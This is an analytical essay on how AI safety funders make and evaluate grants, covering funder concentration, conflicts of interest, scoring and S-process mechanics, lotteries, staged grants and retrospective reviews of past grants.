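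When one funder has most of the money, its mistakes are also hard for others to correct. If Coefficient Giving wrongly turned down a research group that needs $5 million a year, the group would have to persuade several smaller funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations averaged about $550,000 in 2026. Those funders may take the refusal as evidence against the group. Researchers who disagree with Coefficient Giving's strategy also have reason to keep quiet if they may need its money.

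### Do donors follow the largest funder?

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety donors follow Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). MIRI's poor fundraiser after Open Philanthropy's 2016 review does not settle the question, because donors may have trusted the doubts published in the review or expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI.

In an online discussion of MIRI, one participant said Open Philanthropy's support had not been a major factor in their opinion of the organisation. They may well have been right, though people often misjudge what has influenced them. They also recalled that the foundation had thought MIRI's early work was "pretty terrible", whereas its published verdict was that the work was nontrivial but unimpressive. A verdict can change like this as people repeat it from memory, so it also helps to have the reasons in writing.

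Later funding is ambiguous evidence. Halcyon Futures, which helps start AI safety organisations, reports that its projects have led to $500 million in follow-on funding, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Later funders may have trusted Halcyon's judgement, or looked at the organisations themselves and agreed.

The question will matter more once Anthropic's newly rich employees begin to give. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* predicts that a meaningful fraction of these few thousand people will want to support AI safety. Most will have no grantmaking experience, and one of the easiest things for them to check will be whether an organisation has recently received a grant from Coefficient Giving.

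### Advisors with the same background

A funder that asks several advisors may still get close to one opinion. After Open Philanthropy made a grant to the AI company OpenAI, a critic pointed out that all four technical advisors from the 2016 review of MIRI either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to AI safety based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, by then worked for OpenAI. These advisors were likely to be sceptical of MIRI's approach, but the critic saw no sign that Open Philanthropy had asked researchers from MIRI's side of the field to examine the OpenAI grant in the same way.

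If k advisors are equally accurate and c is the correlation between their errors, their average opinion is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, four advisors are worth only 1.6 independent ones. Adding more advisors of the same kind can never bring the total above 2.

Nobody has measured this correlation for the four advisors, and they did not agree about everything. They agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was unlikely to help if transformative AI came soon and through deep learning. Their shared background could have affected this judgement more than it would affect their opinion of a proof. But people who share a background can also all be right, and the most capable AI systems since then have come from deep learning.

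Someone fairly critical of deep learning replied that the grant to OpenAI was still a good idea. They could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew MIRI's work better than Christiano, who had started with its approach and gradually moved towards machine learning. This made his scepticism more informative than that of someone who had never taken the approach seriously. But they agreed that Open Philanthropy's public account of the grant did not reflect well on the funder, and that people were right to demand better.

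The critic responded by naming eight other people who had discussed MIRI's research on a specialist forum. Three of them had joined MIRI, but only after the 2016 grant. Open Philanthropy therefore had more candidates than the reply suggested, but people who spend their free time on MIRI's problems are likely to think those problems are worth solving. A funder could have consulted both kinds of expert, expecting them to err in different directions.

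Grantmakers can also share a background. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund, examined the careers of people working on AI safety grants at five large funders. He found the equivalent of 5 experts in political advocacy and 19 academic-style researchers, counting people with only some political experience as a fraction of an expert. He had also estimated that the field employed about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy. He concluded that grantmakers were probably biased towards people like themselves.

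This may be true, but the two ratios are weak evidence for it. Funders who believed for good reasons that research was more useful would also have hired and funded researchers. The count relied on public profiles and his own categories, and he had a stake in the conclusion. A better test would be to give researchers and former political staff the same applications and see whether the two groups rank them differently.

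He also found nobody on these teams who had previously made grants outside effective altruism. If there was indeed nobody, the funders had learned their methods largely from one another, so they may make the same mistakes about a group even if they never discuss it.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Open Philanthropy recognised in 2016 that its grants might come from "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". By a more recent estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and many of them know the applicants. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* recalls being told that grantmakers need to be fairly senior and focused on AI safety, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. People with that background will often have worked with the applicants or their rivals.

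A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund once explained how the fund handled conflicts of interest. Managers recorded their votes on every application in a shared spreadsheet. Anyone who might have a conflict, or suspected that a colleague had one, described it next to the application. The other managers then decided whether the person with the possible conflict should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto a grant. If a conflicted manager's vote had affected the result, the fund disclosed the conflict when it publicly explained the grant, and sometimes added an assessment by a manager with less of a connection.

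A fund manager later described roughly when people should withdraw:

- definitely, for a romantic partner
- very probably, for an employer, an employee or someone they live with
- probably, for a close friend
- not by default for other relationships, though they should disclose them

The manager defended this as a balance between avoiding conflicts and using what people know about one another. The head of the Center for AI Policy objected that researchers who know each other mainly through their work can still recommend funding each other, which makes it harder for outsiders to be considered fairly.

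A former colleague may be the only person who knows whether an applicant finishes what they start. If a funder excludes everyone with such knowledge, the decision is left to people who have only the written application to go by. The funder can instead ask the colleague for information without giving them a vote, but this limits the colleague's influence only if the committee members can question what they say. If nobody else understands the subject, the committee will probably follow the colleague anyway.

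The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried something similar with whole organisations. In 2026 it invited nine of them, including FAR.AI, to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do harm as well as good. Each could approve, disapprove or abstain, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the panel has no power to decide. Organisations in the same field may know a great deal about one another's work, but they may also compete for the same staff and grants. Five of the nine remain anonymous, so donors cannot check those five for such conflicts.

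Financial interests are easier to remove. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it normally keeps no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. It donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so it will not profit from the policies it funds. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Neither rule covers friendship or loyalty to a line of research.

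Funders can also look for founders outside their immediate networks. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that much of one grantmaking team's success in building large new organisations has come from doing this. This is the team's own account, but it suggests that funders can spend time getting to know people they could not otherwise assess.

### Do silent funders deserve trust?

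The head of the Center for AI Policy also argued that private donors should judge political projects themselves instead of deferring to large funders. He wrote that funders' judgements do not obviously deserve deference if the funders cannot or will not explain their methods. He said he had never learned what Open Philanthropy thought a group like his should achieve with $2 million, such as how many bills it should help edit or how many meetings it should hold with congressional officials. He sent a draft of his criticism to the five funders a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but none gave him an explanation that satisfied him.

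A donor can reasonably trust a funder that has often been right, even if it doesn't explain its decisions. This is especially true in AI safety, where few grants have results that outsiders can check, so donors have little else to go by.

Even so, a donor who stops deferring to funders gains only if their own judgement is better. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a silent funder is right about 80% of groups, and a 40% chance that it does no better than a coin toss. On average it will be right 68% of the time, so a donor who is right 60% of the time would do better to defer. The advice to stop deferring therefore suits donors with no relevant experience much less than those who know something the funders do not, such as a former congressional aide judging an advocacy group.

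Funders leave large gaps in the public record. In November 2026 the *AI safety funder bulletin* found that Coefficient Giving's database did not include its $160 million grant to Resolution or a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, although Coefficient Giving had announced both elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of the AI grants it said it was finalising in June. The Long-Term Future Fund's last detailed report on its grants covered the period up to March 2024.

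Funders have reasons for publishing little. Writing explanations takes time, which Coefficient Giving says is its main constraint. Some information belongs to other people, such as the 2017 review of MIRI that Open Philanthropy did not have permission to share. Publishing doubts about a grantee can also hurt an organisation the funder wants to help. And if program officers have to defend every grant in public, they may choose the grants that are easiest to defend, as Karnofsky feared they would when explaining grants to him.

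A defender of the 2017 grant to MIRI also argued that a funder that bets on rare successes will sometimes look foolish to people who lack its context, which may take many conversations to convey. The defender warned too that if a funder announced exactly what it wanted, existing research teams would describe their current work in those terms.

A funder that gives the first reason is asking donors to trust it on the same grounds that MIRI gave reviewers for trusting its choice of problems. The claim may be true in both cases, but outsiders can't check it in either. The second reason is a good argument for keeping some criteria private before a competition, but not for withholding an explanation after the grant.

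Even without solving all these problems, funders could publish whether they had examined the work themselves or relied on someone else's opinion, and whether they had reached a view before learning who else was giving. This would take a few sentences per grant and reveal little confidential information. A donor who saw three grants to the same group could then tell whether all three funders had examined its work or only one had.

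## How do funders organise their decisions, and does the procedure help?

The same opinions can lead to different funding decisions, depending on how the funder combines them. Suppose three grantmakers score two research groups from −5 to +5. They give one group 3, 3 and 3, and the other 5, 5 and −3. If the fund requires an average of at least 2.5, it will support the first group and reject the second, whose average is 2.33. If it instead lets each grantmaker spend part of the budget on personal favourites, it will support the second group and may well overlook the first.

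### Scores and averages

The ARM Fund, which supports work to reduce risks from AI, decides grants by average score. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, a principal investigator studies each application, writes up its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other fund managers can then read the application and the write-up and add their own scores. The grant passes if the average exceeds a threshold, which the fund expects to set between 2.5 and 3. Reviewers with other expertise, such as charity law, then check the approved grants, almost all of which pass.

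The Long-Term Future Fund used the same scale. Its threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. A higher threshold especially disadvantages work that divides opinion. Scores of 5, 5 and −2 average 2.67, which would have been enough before the rise but not after it, while three scores of 3 would have passed both times.

The procedure relies heavily on the principal investigator's knowledge, because the other managers read that person's assessment before they score. If the investigator gives a 5 and two colleagues would each give a 1, the average is 2.33 and the application fails. If reading the assessment moves both colleagues halfway towards the investigator's score, they each give a 3, and the application passes with 3.67. The fund could find out how often this happens by asking colleagues for a score before they read the assessment.

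A low score from one manager can be a good reason to reject a grant. ARM Fund worries about projects that speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe, and the manager who gives a −5 may be the only one who has noticed the danger. The cap on high scores is more of a problem, because the fund also wants to back projects that will probably fail but could be extremely valuable. A manager who thinks such a project is worth ten times as much as one that deserves a 4 can only give it a 5.

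### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, judge how useful each extra dollar would be. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the S stands for simulation, because an app simulates how different people would spend the money. In 2026 a round takes six to eight months and works roughly as follows:

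1. About 40 trusted people called Speculators, who have some $20 million between them, make quick grants to applicants they like. Only these applicants are guaranteed consideration in the main round, although a recommender can add others.
2. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest and vote on whether a colleague with a conflict should stay out of a decision. They must at least skim every guaranteed application, and they choose which ones to investigate.
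3. For each group, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much a further dollar would be worth. The curve can fall or stay level but never rise.
4. The recommenders meet several times. The app shows where they disagree most, they vote on what to discuss, and they can change their curves until the last meeting ends.
5. The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs.
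6. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. At each turn it assigns a small sum ($1,000 in one earlier round) to whichever group that recommender values most at that point. The funder can adjust the results.

Suppose a theorist and an engineer direct $100,000 each, in steps of $50,000. They put these values on the first and second $50,000 that each group receives:

| Group | Theorist | Engineer |
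|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, then 6 | 0, then 0 |
| Training course | 7, then 4 | 7, then 4 |
| Software group | 0, then 0 | 9, then 5 |

The theorist goes first and gives $50,000 to the theory group. The engineer gives $50,000 to the software group. The theorist now values the training course at 7 and more theory at 6, so the course gets $50,000. The engineer also wanted to fund the course, but values a second $50,000 for it at only 4, and so gives the software group another $50,000, bringing its total to $100,000. If the engineer had gone first, the theory group would have received the larger sum. The order matters much less when they give in steps of $1,000.

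A committee that averaged the two recommenders' values would have given the extra $50,000 to the training course. A second $50,000 has an average value of 4 at the training course, 3 at the theory group and 2.5 at the software group.

A recommender gains nothing by exaggerating everything, because doubling all the theorist's numbers would not change the order of the theorist's choices. But understating can help. If the theorist pretended that the course was worthless, the engineer would pay for it, and the theorist could give the theory group the full $100,000. The recommender who described that earlier round thought colleagues had tried to cooperate and had not used such tactics.

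In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a simulated recommender that used the average of all the recommenders' curves. According to the fund, the simulated recommender recommended $676,000 for FAR.AI, more than for any other group, and nothing for MIRI or PIBBSS. The three recommenders on the track concerned with freedom had backed MIRI and PIBBSS strongly and recommended only $10,000 for FAR.AI. This is consistent with averages favouring groups that nobody dislikes, but the simulated recommender may also have recommended nothing for MIRI because the others had already recommended so much.

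The outcome depends heavily on whom the funder trusts. The freedom track's three recommenders recommended $13.99 million in total, an average of $4.7 million each. The main track's six recommenders averaged $2.5 million, and the fairness track's three averaged $0.6 million. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness tracks each to direct $2–4 million.

### What one enthusiast can do

The S-process lets one recommender fund a group that the others think is a mistake, unless they can change that person's mind. This is useful for finding unusual work, but it leads to more bad grants. Suppose six people judge separately, and each has a 20% chance of becoming enthusiastic about a good but unusual group and a 10% chance for a poor one. The chance that at least one of them becomes enthusiastic is then about 74% for the good group and 47% for the poor one.

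| Enthusiasts needed for a grant | Good groups funded | Poor groups funded |
|---|---|---|
| One of six | 74% | 47% |
| Two of six | 34% | 11% |
| Four of six | 2% | 0.1% |

If 10 out of 100 such groups are good, a fund that needs one enthusiast to approve a grant will support about 7 good groups and 42 poor ones. If all the grants are the same size and the poor groups achieve nothing, each good group must produce nearly seven times the value of its grant for the fund to break even. Requiring two enthusiasts lowers the break-even return to about four times the grant, but the fund misses two thirds of the good groups. The right rule therefore depends on how valuable the rare successes are, which is what AI safety funders find hardest to estimate.

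In practice, a limited budget restrains enthusiasts because funding one application means giving up others. This restraint was weak in the earlier round, which gave out $9.6 million. The recommender thought that any member of the group, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it because there were too few good grants to make. An application therefore only had to seem better than leaving the money unspent.

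Applicants could also get more by asking for more. By default, the app assumed that a group's first dollar was worth the most and that the value of each further dollar fell steadily, reaching zero at the last dollar the group could use. Suppose two groups' first dollars are equally valuable, but one group asks for $100,000 and the other for $1 million. If the money runs out when the next dollar to either group is worth half as much as the first, they get $50,000 and $500,000. The developers planned to let recommenders draw other shapes, but a curve that never rises still can't describe a project that needs $300,000 to hire a team and can do nothing useful with less.

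More than a quarter of the 2025 recommendations, $9.7 million, were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give as well. Most of MIRI's $1,607,000 was a matching pledge. Matching brings in the judgement of donors outside the process, though they may give mainly because of the pledge.

### Regranting

Manifund's regrantors can make grants without persuading a committee. This suits a researcher who meets a promising newcomer and can judge the idea at once. Like people-based giving, it depends heavily on choosing the right person, and a regrantor's blind spots or friendships can go unchallenged.

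*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* argues that Manifund chose some excellent regrantors but picked others for their high profile. It also says that several of the best made few grants, and that applicants could not easily tell whether anyone with a budget would read their proposal. Someone from Manifund agreed that regrantors were less active than they should be and explained that many grants go out in the last months of the year. They disagreed about the choice of regrantors and asked the critic to judge them by their grants.

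Inactive regrantors remove much of the benefit of having many judges. If each of 13 regrantors has a 20% chance of funding an unusual proposal they read, the proposal has a 95% chance of finding a supporter when all 13 read it, but only a 59% chance when four do.

### A call with expert review

Governments more often announce a competition and ask experts to judge the entries. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI assessed more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers then examined these proposals in depth, a moderation board considered them, and 60 won funding.

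About 95% of the rejections came before the in-depth review. Roughly 13% of applicants reached this second stage, and 59% of those succeeded. The procedure uses more specialist knowledge than the others, but the specialists cannot rescue a good idea rejected at the first assessment. Judging every application for feasibility may also favour projects with a clear plan over exploratory work. The *Opinionated Review* argues that the programme's research priorities mostly avoided the hardest part of the problem, though its writer had seen few of the grants.

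The Alignment Project's winners range from economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour to physicists who want to make AI training more predictable. An economist and a physicist can each judge whether a proposal in their own field is sound, but somebody still has to compare the two proposals. Stafford points out in *Distributed Peer Review* that sending proposals to different specialists only delays this comparison. In the Alignment Project, it probably falls largely to the board.

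### The dispute over written criteria

The head of the Center for AI Policy argued in 2025 that AI safety grantmaking was far too informal. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness services in the United States. Those competitions used a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points for each. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised, 3 for getting clients health insurance and 2 for helping them earn more. Independent judges scored what the organisers could not count, and the organisers published the results.

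He found no such system at the five large AI safety funders he examined. Open Philanthropy published criteria, such as an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but weighed them "holistically", and its rejection letter contained no scores. ARM Fund also lists what it looks for without saying how much each item counts. So it is more accurate to say that funders lack written weights than written criteria.

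He thought these teams made worse decisions because they lacked political and outside grantmaking experience. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had told him that they mostly deferred to people in Washington when judging his group. He wanted funders to hire at least ten experienced political advocates and ten professional grantmakers. Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and he estimated that a twentieth of a normal administrative budget for that amount of grantmaking would provide $600,000 a year to design rubrics and explain them to applicants.

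One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles, so it had no criteria they all shared. Another manager had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms" (one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe). By 2025 the manager had concluded that such estimates were very difficult to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make their best guess. A third grantmaker feared that if funders counted meetings with members of Congress, advocates would arrange hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff.

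The critic answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and can overrule the total score if it writes down why. He said that restaurants know what food inspectors look for, and the inspections still make them cleaner. Those inspections are useful because everyone knows that a clean kitchen makes food safer, but nobody knows how many citations of a paper on agent theory make a catastrophe less likely.

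Rubrics can also go wrong because they add points together. Suppose a funder gives up to 10 points each for publications, citations and the importance of the problem. A productive group working on a minor problem gets 9, 9 and 2, totalling 20. A less productive group working on a crucial problem gets 4, 4 and 10, totalling 18, and loses. But excellent work on a problem that doesn't matter achieves little, so it would make more sense to add the first two scores and multiply by the third, which gives the productive group 36 and the other 80. A funder can write its rubric this way, but the result then depends mostly on the importance score, which is still one person's opinion.

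Informal judgement also favours projects that are easy to assess. In *some ways i think about evaluating grant applications*, a grant evaluator reports almost always liking projects that compile public information, because they are obviously useful, unlikely to fail and need little specialist knowledge to judge. These are sensible reasons to fund a cheap project, but if everyone at a fund thought this way, it would neglect research that only a specialist can appreciate.

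The *Opinionated Review* makes a complaint that is nearly the opposite of the critic's. It says that Open Philanthropy relied too much on credentials and other visible signs of merit, and should hire some of the very few people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits. Neither a rubric nor experience at an ordinary foundation would help much in judging such research.

Both complaints can be right, because they are mostly about different grants. A former congressional aide can tell whether an advocacy group has influenced a bill, and a mathematician can tell whether a theorem is a real advance. Someone who asked the managers about their hiring problems suggested that professional grantmakers could examine budgets, staffing and targets, while technical experts advised part-time on the research. This would save the experts' time, though the professionals might reject strange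 but important work before the experts saw it. More training is also coming. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* was written by someone who was developing a course for AI safety grantmakers in July 2026.

### Procedures that science funders have tested

Few of these arguments rest on a direct comparison of procedures, though science funders have made some. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tried *distributed peer review*, in which every applicant also reviews other applications, alongside its usual method. Each applicant scored four or five. Stafford, one of the researchers who evaluated the trial, thinks it showed that the method is feasible. The two methods' choices of winners only partly overlapped. The team also calculated that running the distributed review again would be very unlikely to produce the same winners.

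According to Stafford, no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, enough reviewers normally will, but only if there are real differences between the proposals. If those differences are so small that one review has a reliability of only 0.02, it takes 147 reviewers to reach 0.75. Stafford thinks it more likely that reviewers had different standards, some caring most about methods and others about possible impact. He guesses that better training and instructions could make their standards much more consistent, which is a reason to write down criteria even if the points never decide a grant.

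Applicants who review each other's proposals could give rivals low scores, but the researchers found no sign of it. The risk might be greater in a small field like AI safety. An applicant who reviews five proposals can mark down about 5% of their rivals in a competition with 100 applicants, but about 26% in one with 20, where many reviewers would also know whose proposal they were reading.

Because rankings are this unstable, some people think funders should remove the weak proposals and choose among the rest at random, which is called a *partial lottery*. Stafford thinks it is just as reasonable to try to improve the reviews. How much quality a funder loses by using a lottery depends on how many proposals go into it. Suppose a funder can support 20 of 100 proposals, their quality follows a bell curve, and the reviewers' scores have a reliability of 0.5.

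| Method | Average quality of the winners, in standard deviations above all applicants |
|---|---|
| Fund the top 20 | 0.99 |
| Fund the top 15, then draw 5 of the next 10 | 0.97 |
| Draw 20 of the top 50 | 0.56 |

Choosing by lottery among applicants near the cut-off loses almost no useful information, and it saves reviewers from arguing over differences they cannot measure. But if half of all applicants enter the lottery, the funder ignores much of what the reviewers know. Announcing which grants were awarded by lottery makes later funders less likely to mistake luck for a sign of talent. A lottery can't, however, correct bias in the reviews that decide who enters it.

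A funder can also choose people and leave them alone for years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds its investigators for five years at a time, lets them change direction and usually tolerates an early failure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared these investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on shorter NIH grants for specific projects. The institute's investigators published 39% more papers than expected and 96% more among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which suggests that they took more risks.

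Because the comparison was not an experiment, the results may partly reflect promise that the institute recognised but the economists could not measure, or the money and prestige it gave its investigators. Still, simply picking better scientists would not easily explain the increase in failures. The result applies best to AI safety researchers who already have a strong record. A funder who misjudges a researcher and promises them five years of freedom will have to keep funding them for the full five years.

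### Staged grants, prizes and payment for results

Staged grants limit that loss because the funder pays for a short first stage and continues only if that stage goes well. Open Philanthropy's one-year grant to MIRI in 2016, with a strong chance of renewal, was close to this. Speculation Grants also work partly as a first stage, since most successful applicants get money within a month and other people then decide whether those applicants should get more.

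Suppose ten teams each want $500,000, and two of them are good. Funding all ten costs $5 million, or $2.5 million per good team. The funder could instead give each team $100,000 and pay the other $400,000 only to those that pass a test. If 80% of good teams and 20% of poor ones pass, the total cost is $2.28 million for an average of 1.6 good teams, or about $1.4 million each. But if the test is no better than a coin toss, the funder pays an average of $3 million for one good team, which is $500,000 more per good team than funding all ten.

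Funding in stages suits research with informative early results. An interpretability team can show within six months whether its detector works on a small model. A theorist may have nothing to show after a year except a better understanding of why the problem is hard. If the funder insists on results, the theorist will probably prove an easier theorem instead.

A funder that offers a prize does not have to judge applicants. It announces a problem and pays whoever solves it, so an unknown student can beat a famous laboratory. This works when the funder can state exactly what would count as a solution and have someone check it, as with a proof of a particular conjecture. Prizes don't suit research where the hard part is finding the right problem, which is how MIRI described its own work. They also favour people who can afford to work unpaid. A team that must spend $100,000 for a 10% chance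 of winning needs a prize of at least $1 million to break even on average, and more if it can't risk losing the money.

Investors can take on this risk in an *impact market*. An investor pays for a project and receives a certificate, which a funder may buy later if the project succeeds. An investor who pays $20,000 for a 25% chance of selling the certificate for $100,000 would get $25,000 back on average. The funder pays only for successes, and investors who are good at predicting them make money. The blog Astral Codex Ten tried to build such a market. Scene Wiki's *The Survival and Flourishing Fund* quotes an archived post from the blog that lists the fund as one of the market's five partners. Another of the blog's posts, also archived at Scene Wiki, says that no impact market was working for the time being.

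The Survival and Flourishing Fund applies a similar idea to its own judges. The fund says Speculators' budgets can grow after a round through adjustments called "impact futures". This gives Speculators a reason to look for groups that the recommenders will later support. The adjustments reward good judgement only if the recommenders judge well, because a Speculator who predicts the recommenders' mistakes does better than one who avoids those mistakes.

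## Can a funder tell afterwards whether the research made a difference?

Paying for results and learning from past grants both work only if somebody can recognise the results. To estimate a grant's impact, a funder has to know what the research produced, how that output makes a catastrophe less likely, and what would have happened without the grant (the *counterfactual*).

### One grant and four assumptions

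Suppose a funder gives an interpretability group $500,000 to build a detector that finds hidden goals in AI models. It could estimate

reduction in risk = chance that the detector works × chance that AI companies then use it × reduction in risk if they do × chance that nobody else would have built one in time.

With the starting values in the table, the result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.000003, or three micro-dooms, a unit a Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested. Each micro-doom costs about $167,000. The last column shows the result when only one assumption changes.

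| Assumption | Starting value | Other values someone might defend | Resulting micro-dooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector works | 50% | 25% to 75% | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Companies use it | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.75 to 7.5 |
| Using it reduces the chance of catastrophe | by 1 in 10,000 | by 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 to 30 |
| Nobody else would have built one in time | 30% | 5% to 80% | 0.5 to 8 |

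Changing the third assumption alone can move the price of a micro-doom from about $17,000 to about $17 million. The grant buys 0.0006 micro-dooms if all four assumptions take their lowest values and 300 if they all take their highest.

The estimated benefit can also be negative. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the detector would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance that companies would trust it too much, which would raise the risk by 1 in 1,000. The average reduction in risk is then 0.9 × 1/10,000 − 0.1 × 1/1,000 = −1/100,000, so the grant would do slight harm on average.

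Suppose that two years later the detector works and companies use it. The first two assumptions are now known to be true, and the estimate rises from 3 micro-dooms to 30. But the other two are as uncertain as before, and the true figure could still be anywhere from 0.05 to 800 micro-dooms. The funder knows the grant went well but can't say how much good it did to within a factor of 16,000.

### Comparing papers with budgets

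A donor known as Larks looked at output instead of making such calculations. Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks reviewed the organisations working on AI safety, hoping to do for their donors what GiveWell does for donors to global health charities. The last review covered work from December 2020 to November 2021. Larks read a large number of papers, summarised and criticised many of them, and compared each organisation's output with its spending. Larks also divided an organisation's cash and pledges by its next budget to estimate roughly how urgently it needed money.

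The comparison was subjective, with no score per paper or per dollar. Larks concentrated on papers partly because outreach is harder to measure, and relied mostly on public information and a few questions by email. This reduced the bias that comes from knowing people socially, but it left Larks with little evidence about organisations that kept their research private. Larks worried that charlatans would exploit donors who trusted secretive groups, and that donors who did not trust such groups would push researchers to reveal dangerous results to get funding.

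Larks admitted not checking all the proofs and finding strategic essays much easier to judge than technical papers, which Larks considered far more valuable. Large university groups published too much for Larks to cover properly, so their output looked smaller than it was. By 2021 Larks also had many conflicts of interest, could not disclose some of them because of another obligation, and told readers to assume a conflict with every organisation.

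Location was one piece of indirect evidence. Larks mildly preferred organisations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, because the area seemed expensive, socially unhealthy and over-favoured by funders who lived there. A commenter objected that the area had an outstanding record in technology and science, and proposed comparing similar organisations in different places, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London. Larks doubted that there were enough organisations for this, and replied that location matters little once someone has read an organisation's papers. That is right for a group with many publications. Knowing the location might help a funder judge a new group, but the evidence about its effect is poor.

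In 2021 Larks also asked organisations which other organisation they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won by a wide margin. Larks noted that the question favours well-known and socially central organisations, and some respondents may have hoped for grants from the fund, though Larks thought most were sincere.

After a year of reading, Larks gave that year's donation to the same fund, letting other grantmakers choose, because many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little. The review measured average output per dollar, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. If a group publishes ten excellent papers on $1 million but its lead researcher has no time to supervise anyone else, a second million may produce hardly any more.

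The series ended there. Larks had complained in the 2021 edition of having less free time as the field grew, and said that collecting information left less time for analysis. Larks's appeal for a research assistant suggests that one volunteer could no longer keep up.

### Looking up what became of the grants

A funder can also start from its own list of grants and find out what happened to each one. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for two of the fund's grant rounds, at least two years after the money went out. He searched Google and two discussion forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what the fund could have hoped for. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

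| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The six grants with very little information received more money than any other group. The share of grants that did at least as well as expected is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

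Sempere described the results as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which felt disappointing to him, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that backs risky projects. The figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows what success rate a well-run fund of this kind should have. People who had already done similar work did noticeably better, which supports relying on track records, but Sempere saw that this has drawbacks too.

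Sempere counted among the successes a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated a cost of about 7 cents per view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other sources of income. It remained unknown whether any viewers became researchers or donors.

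A grant can meet a funder's expectations without the funder learning whether those expectations made sense. For example, a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow went "as expected". The main evidence was the organiser's report that the money had kept the centre open until it could support itself. The argument for its impact was much the same as it had been three years before.

Sempere shared his notes on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but did not publish them, because he feared that mistakes would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor had already evaluated the grants. A manager of the fund has since agreed that it should publish more evaluations of past grants. The manager said the fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results.

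### Would it have happened anyway?

Manifund looked back at some of its regrants in 2025. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson picked out three that the platform was proud of and called his judgements "low-confidence hot takes". He had recently joined Manifund, which was raising money for its next round. Manifund now counts 331 grants, so three successes are little evidence of how the rest turned out.

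Richardson's account is most useful where he estimates what would have happened without the grant. In late 2023 four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues to find out whether *developmental interpretability*, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was worth pursuing. The team founded an organisation called Timaeus, published many papers and received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found that money anyway, and credited Manifund mainly with getting it started several months sooner.

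Suppose Timaeus had an 80% chance of getting off the ground without Manifund and a 95% chance with it. Then

share of the success due to the grant = (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.95 = 16%.

If the first figure had been 40%, the share would be 58%. Nobody can observe that figure, because Timaeus is a single case and it got the grant. Hoogland was fairly sure that Manifund's support had helped him win later grants, since other funders could see who was backing the work. This makes the early grant more important, but it also means the later grants are not independent evidence that the research was good.

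Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, the new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. This might make the first $143,200 look like a great success. It also means that another small donation to the same research would matter much less, because Resolution can already pay for it.

Manifund also had the most ambitious plan for estimating impact. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* set out to calculate how much good an extra donation would do at each of more than 50 organisations. After about 20 hours, the project had not produced any of these estimates. It had sorted organisations by how they hoped to reduce risk, separating those that check whether an AI system is safe enough to release from those that try to make the system itself safer. Of the 13 non-profits it listed as working on the safety of systems far more capable than people, six were openly seeking donations, and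 the writer was "pretty unsure" how to rank them.

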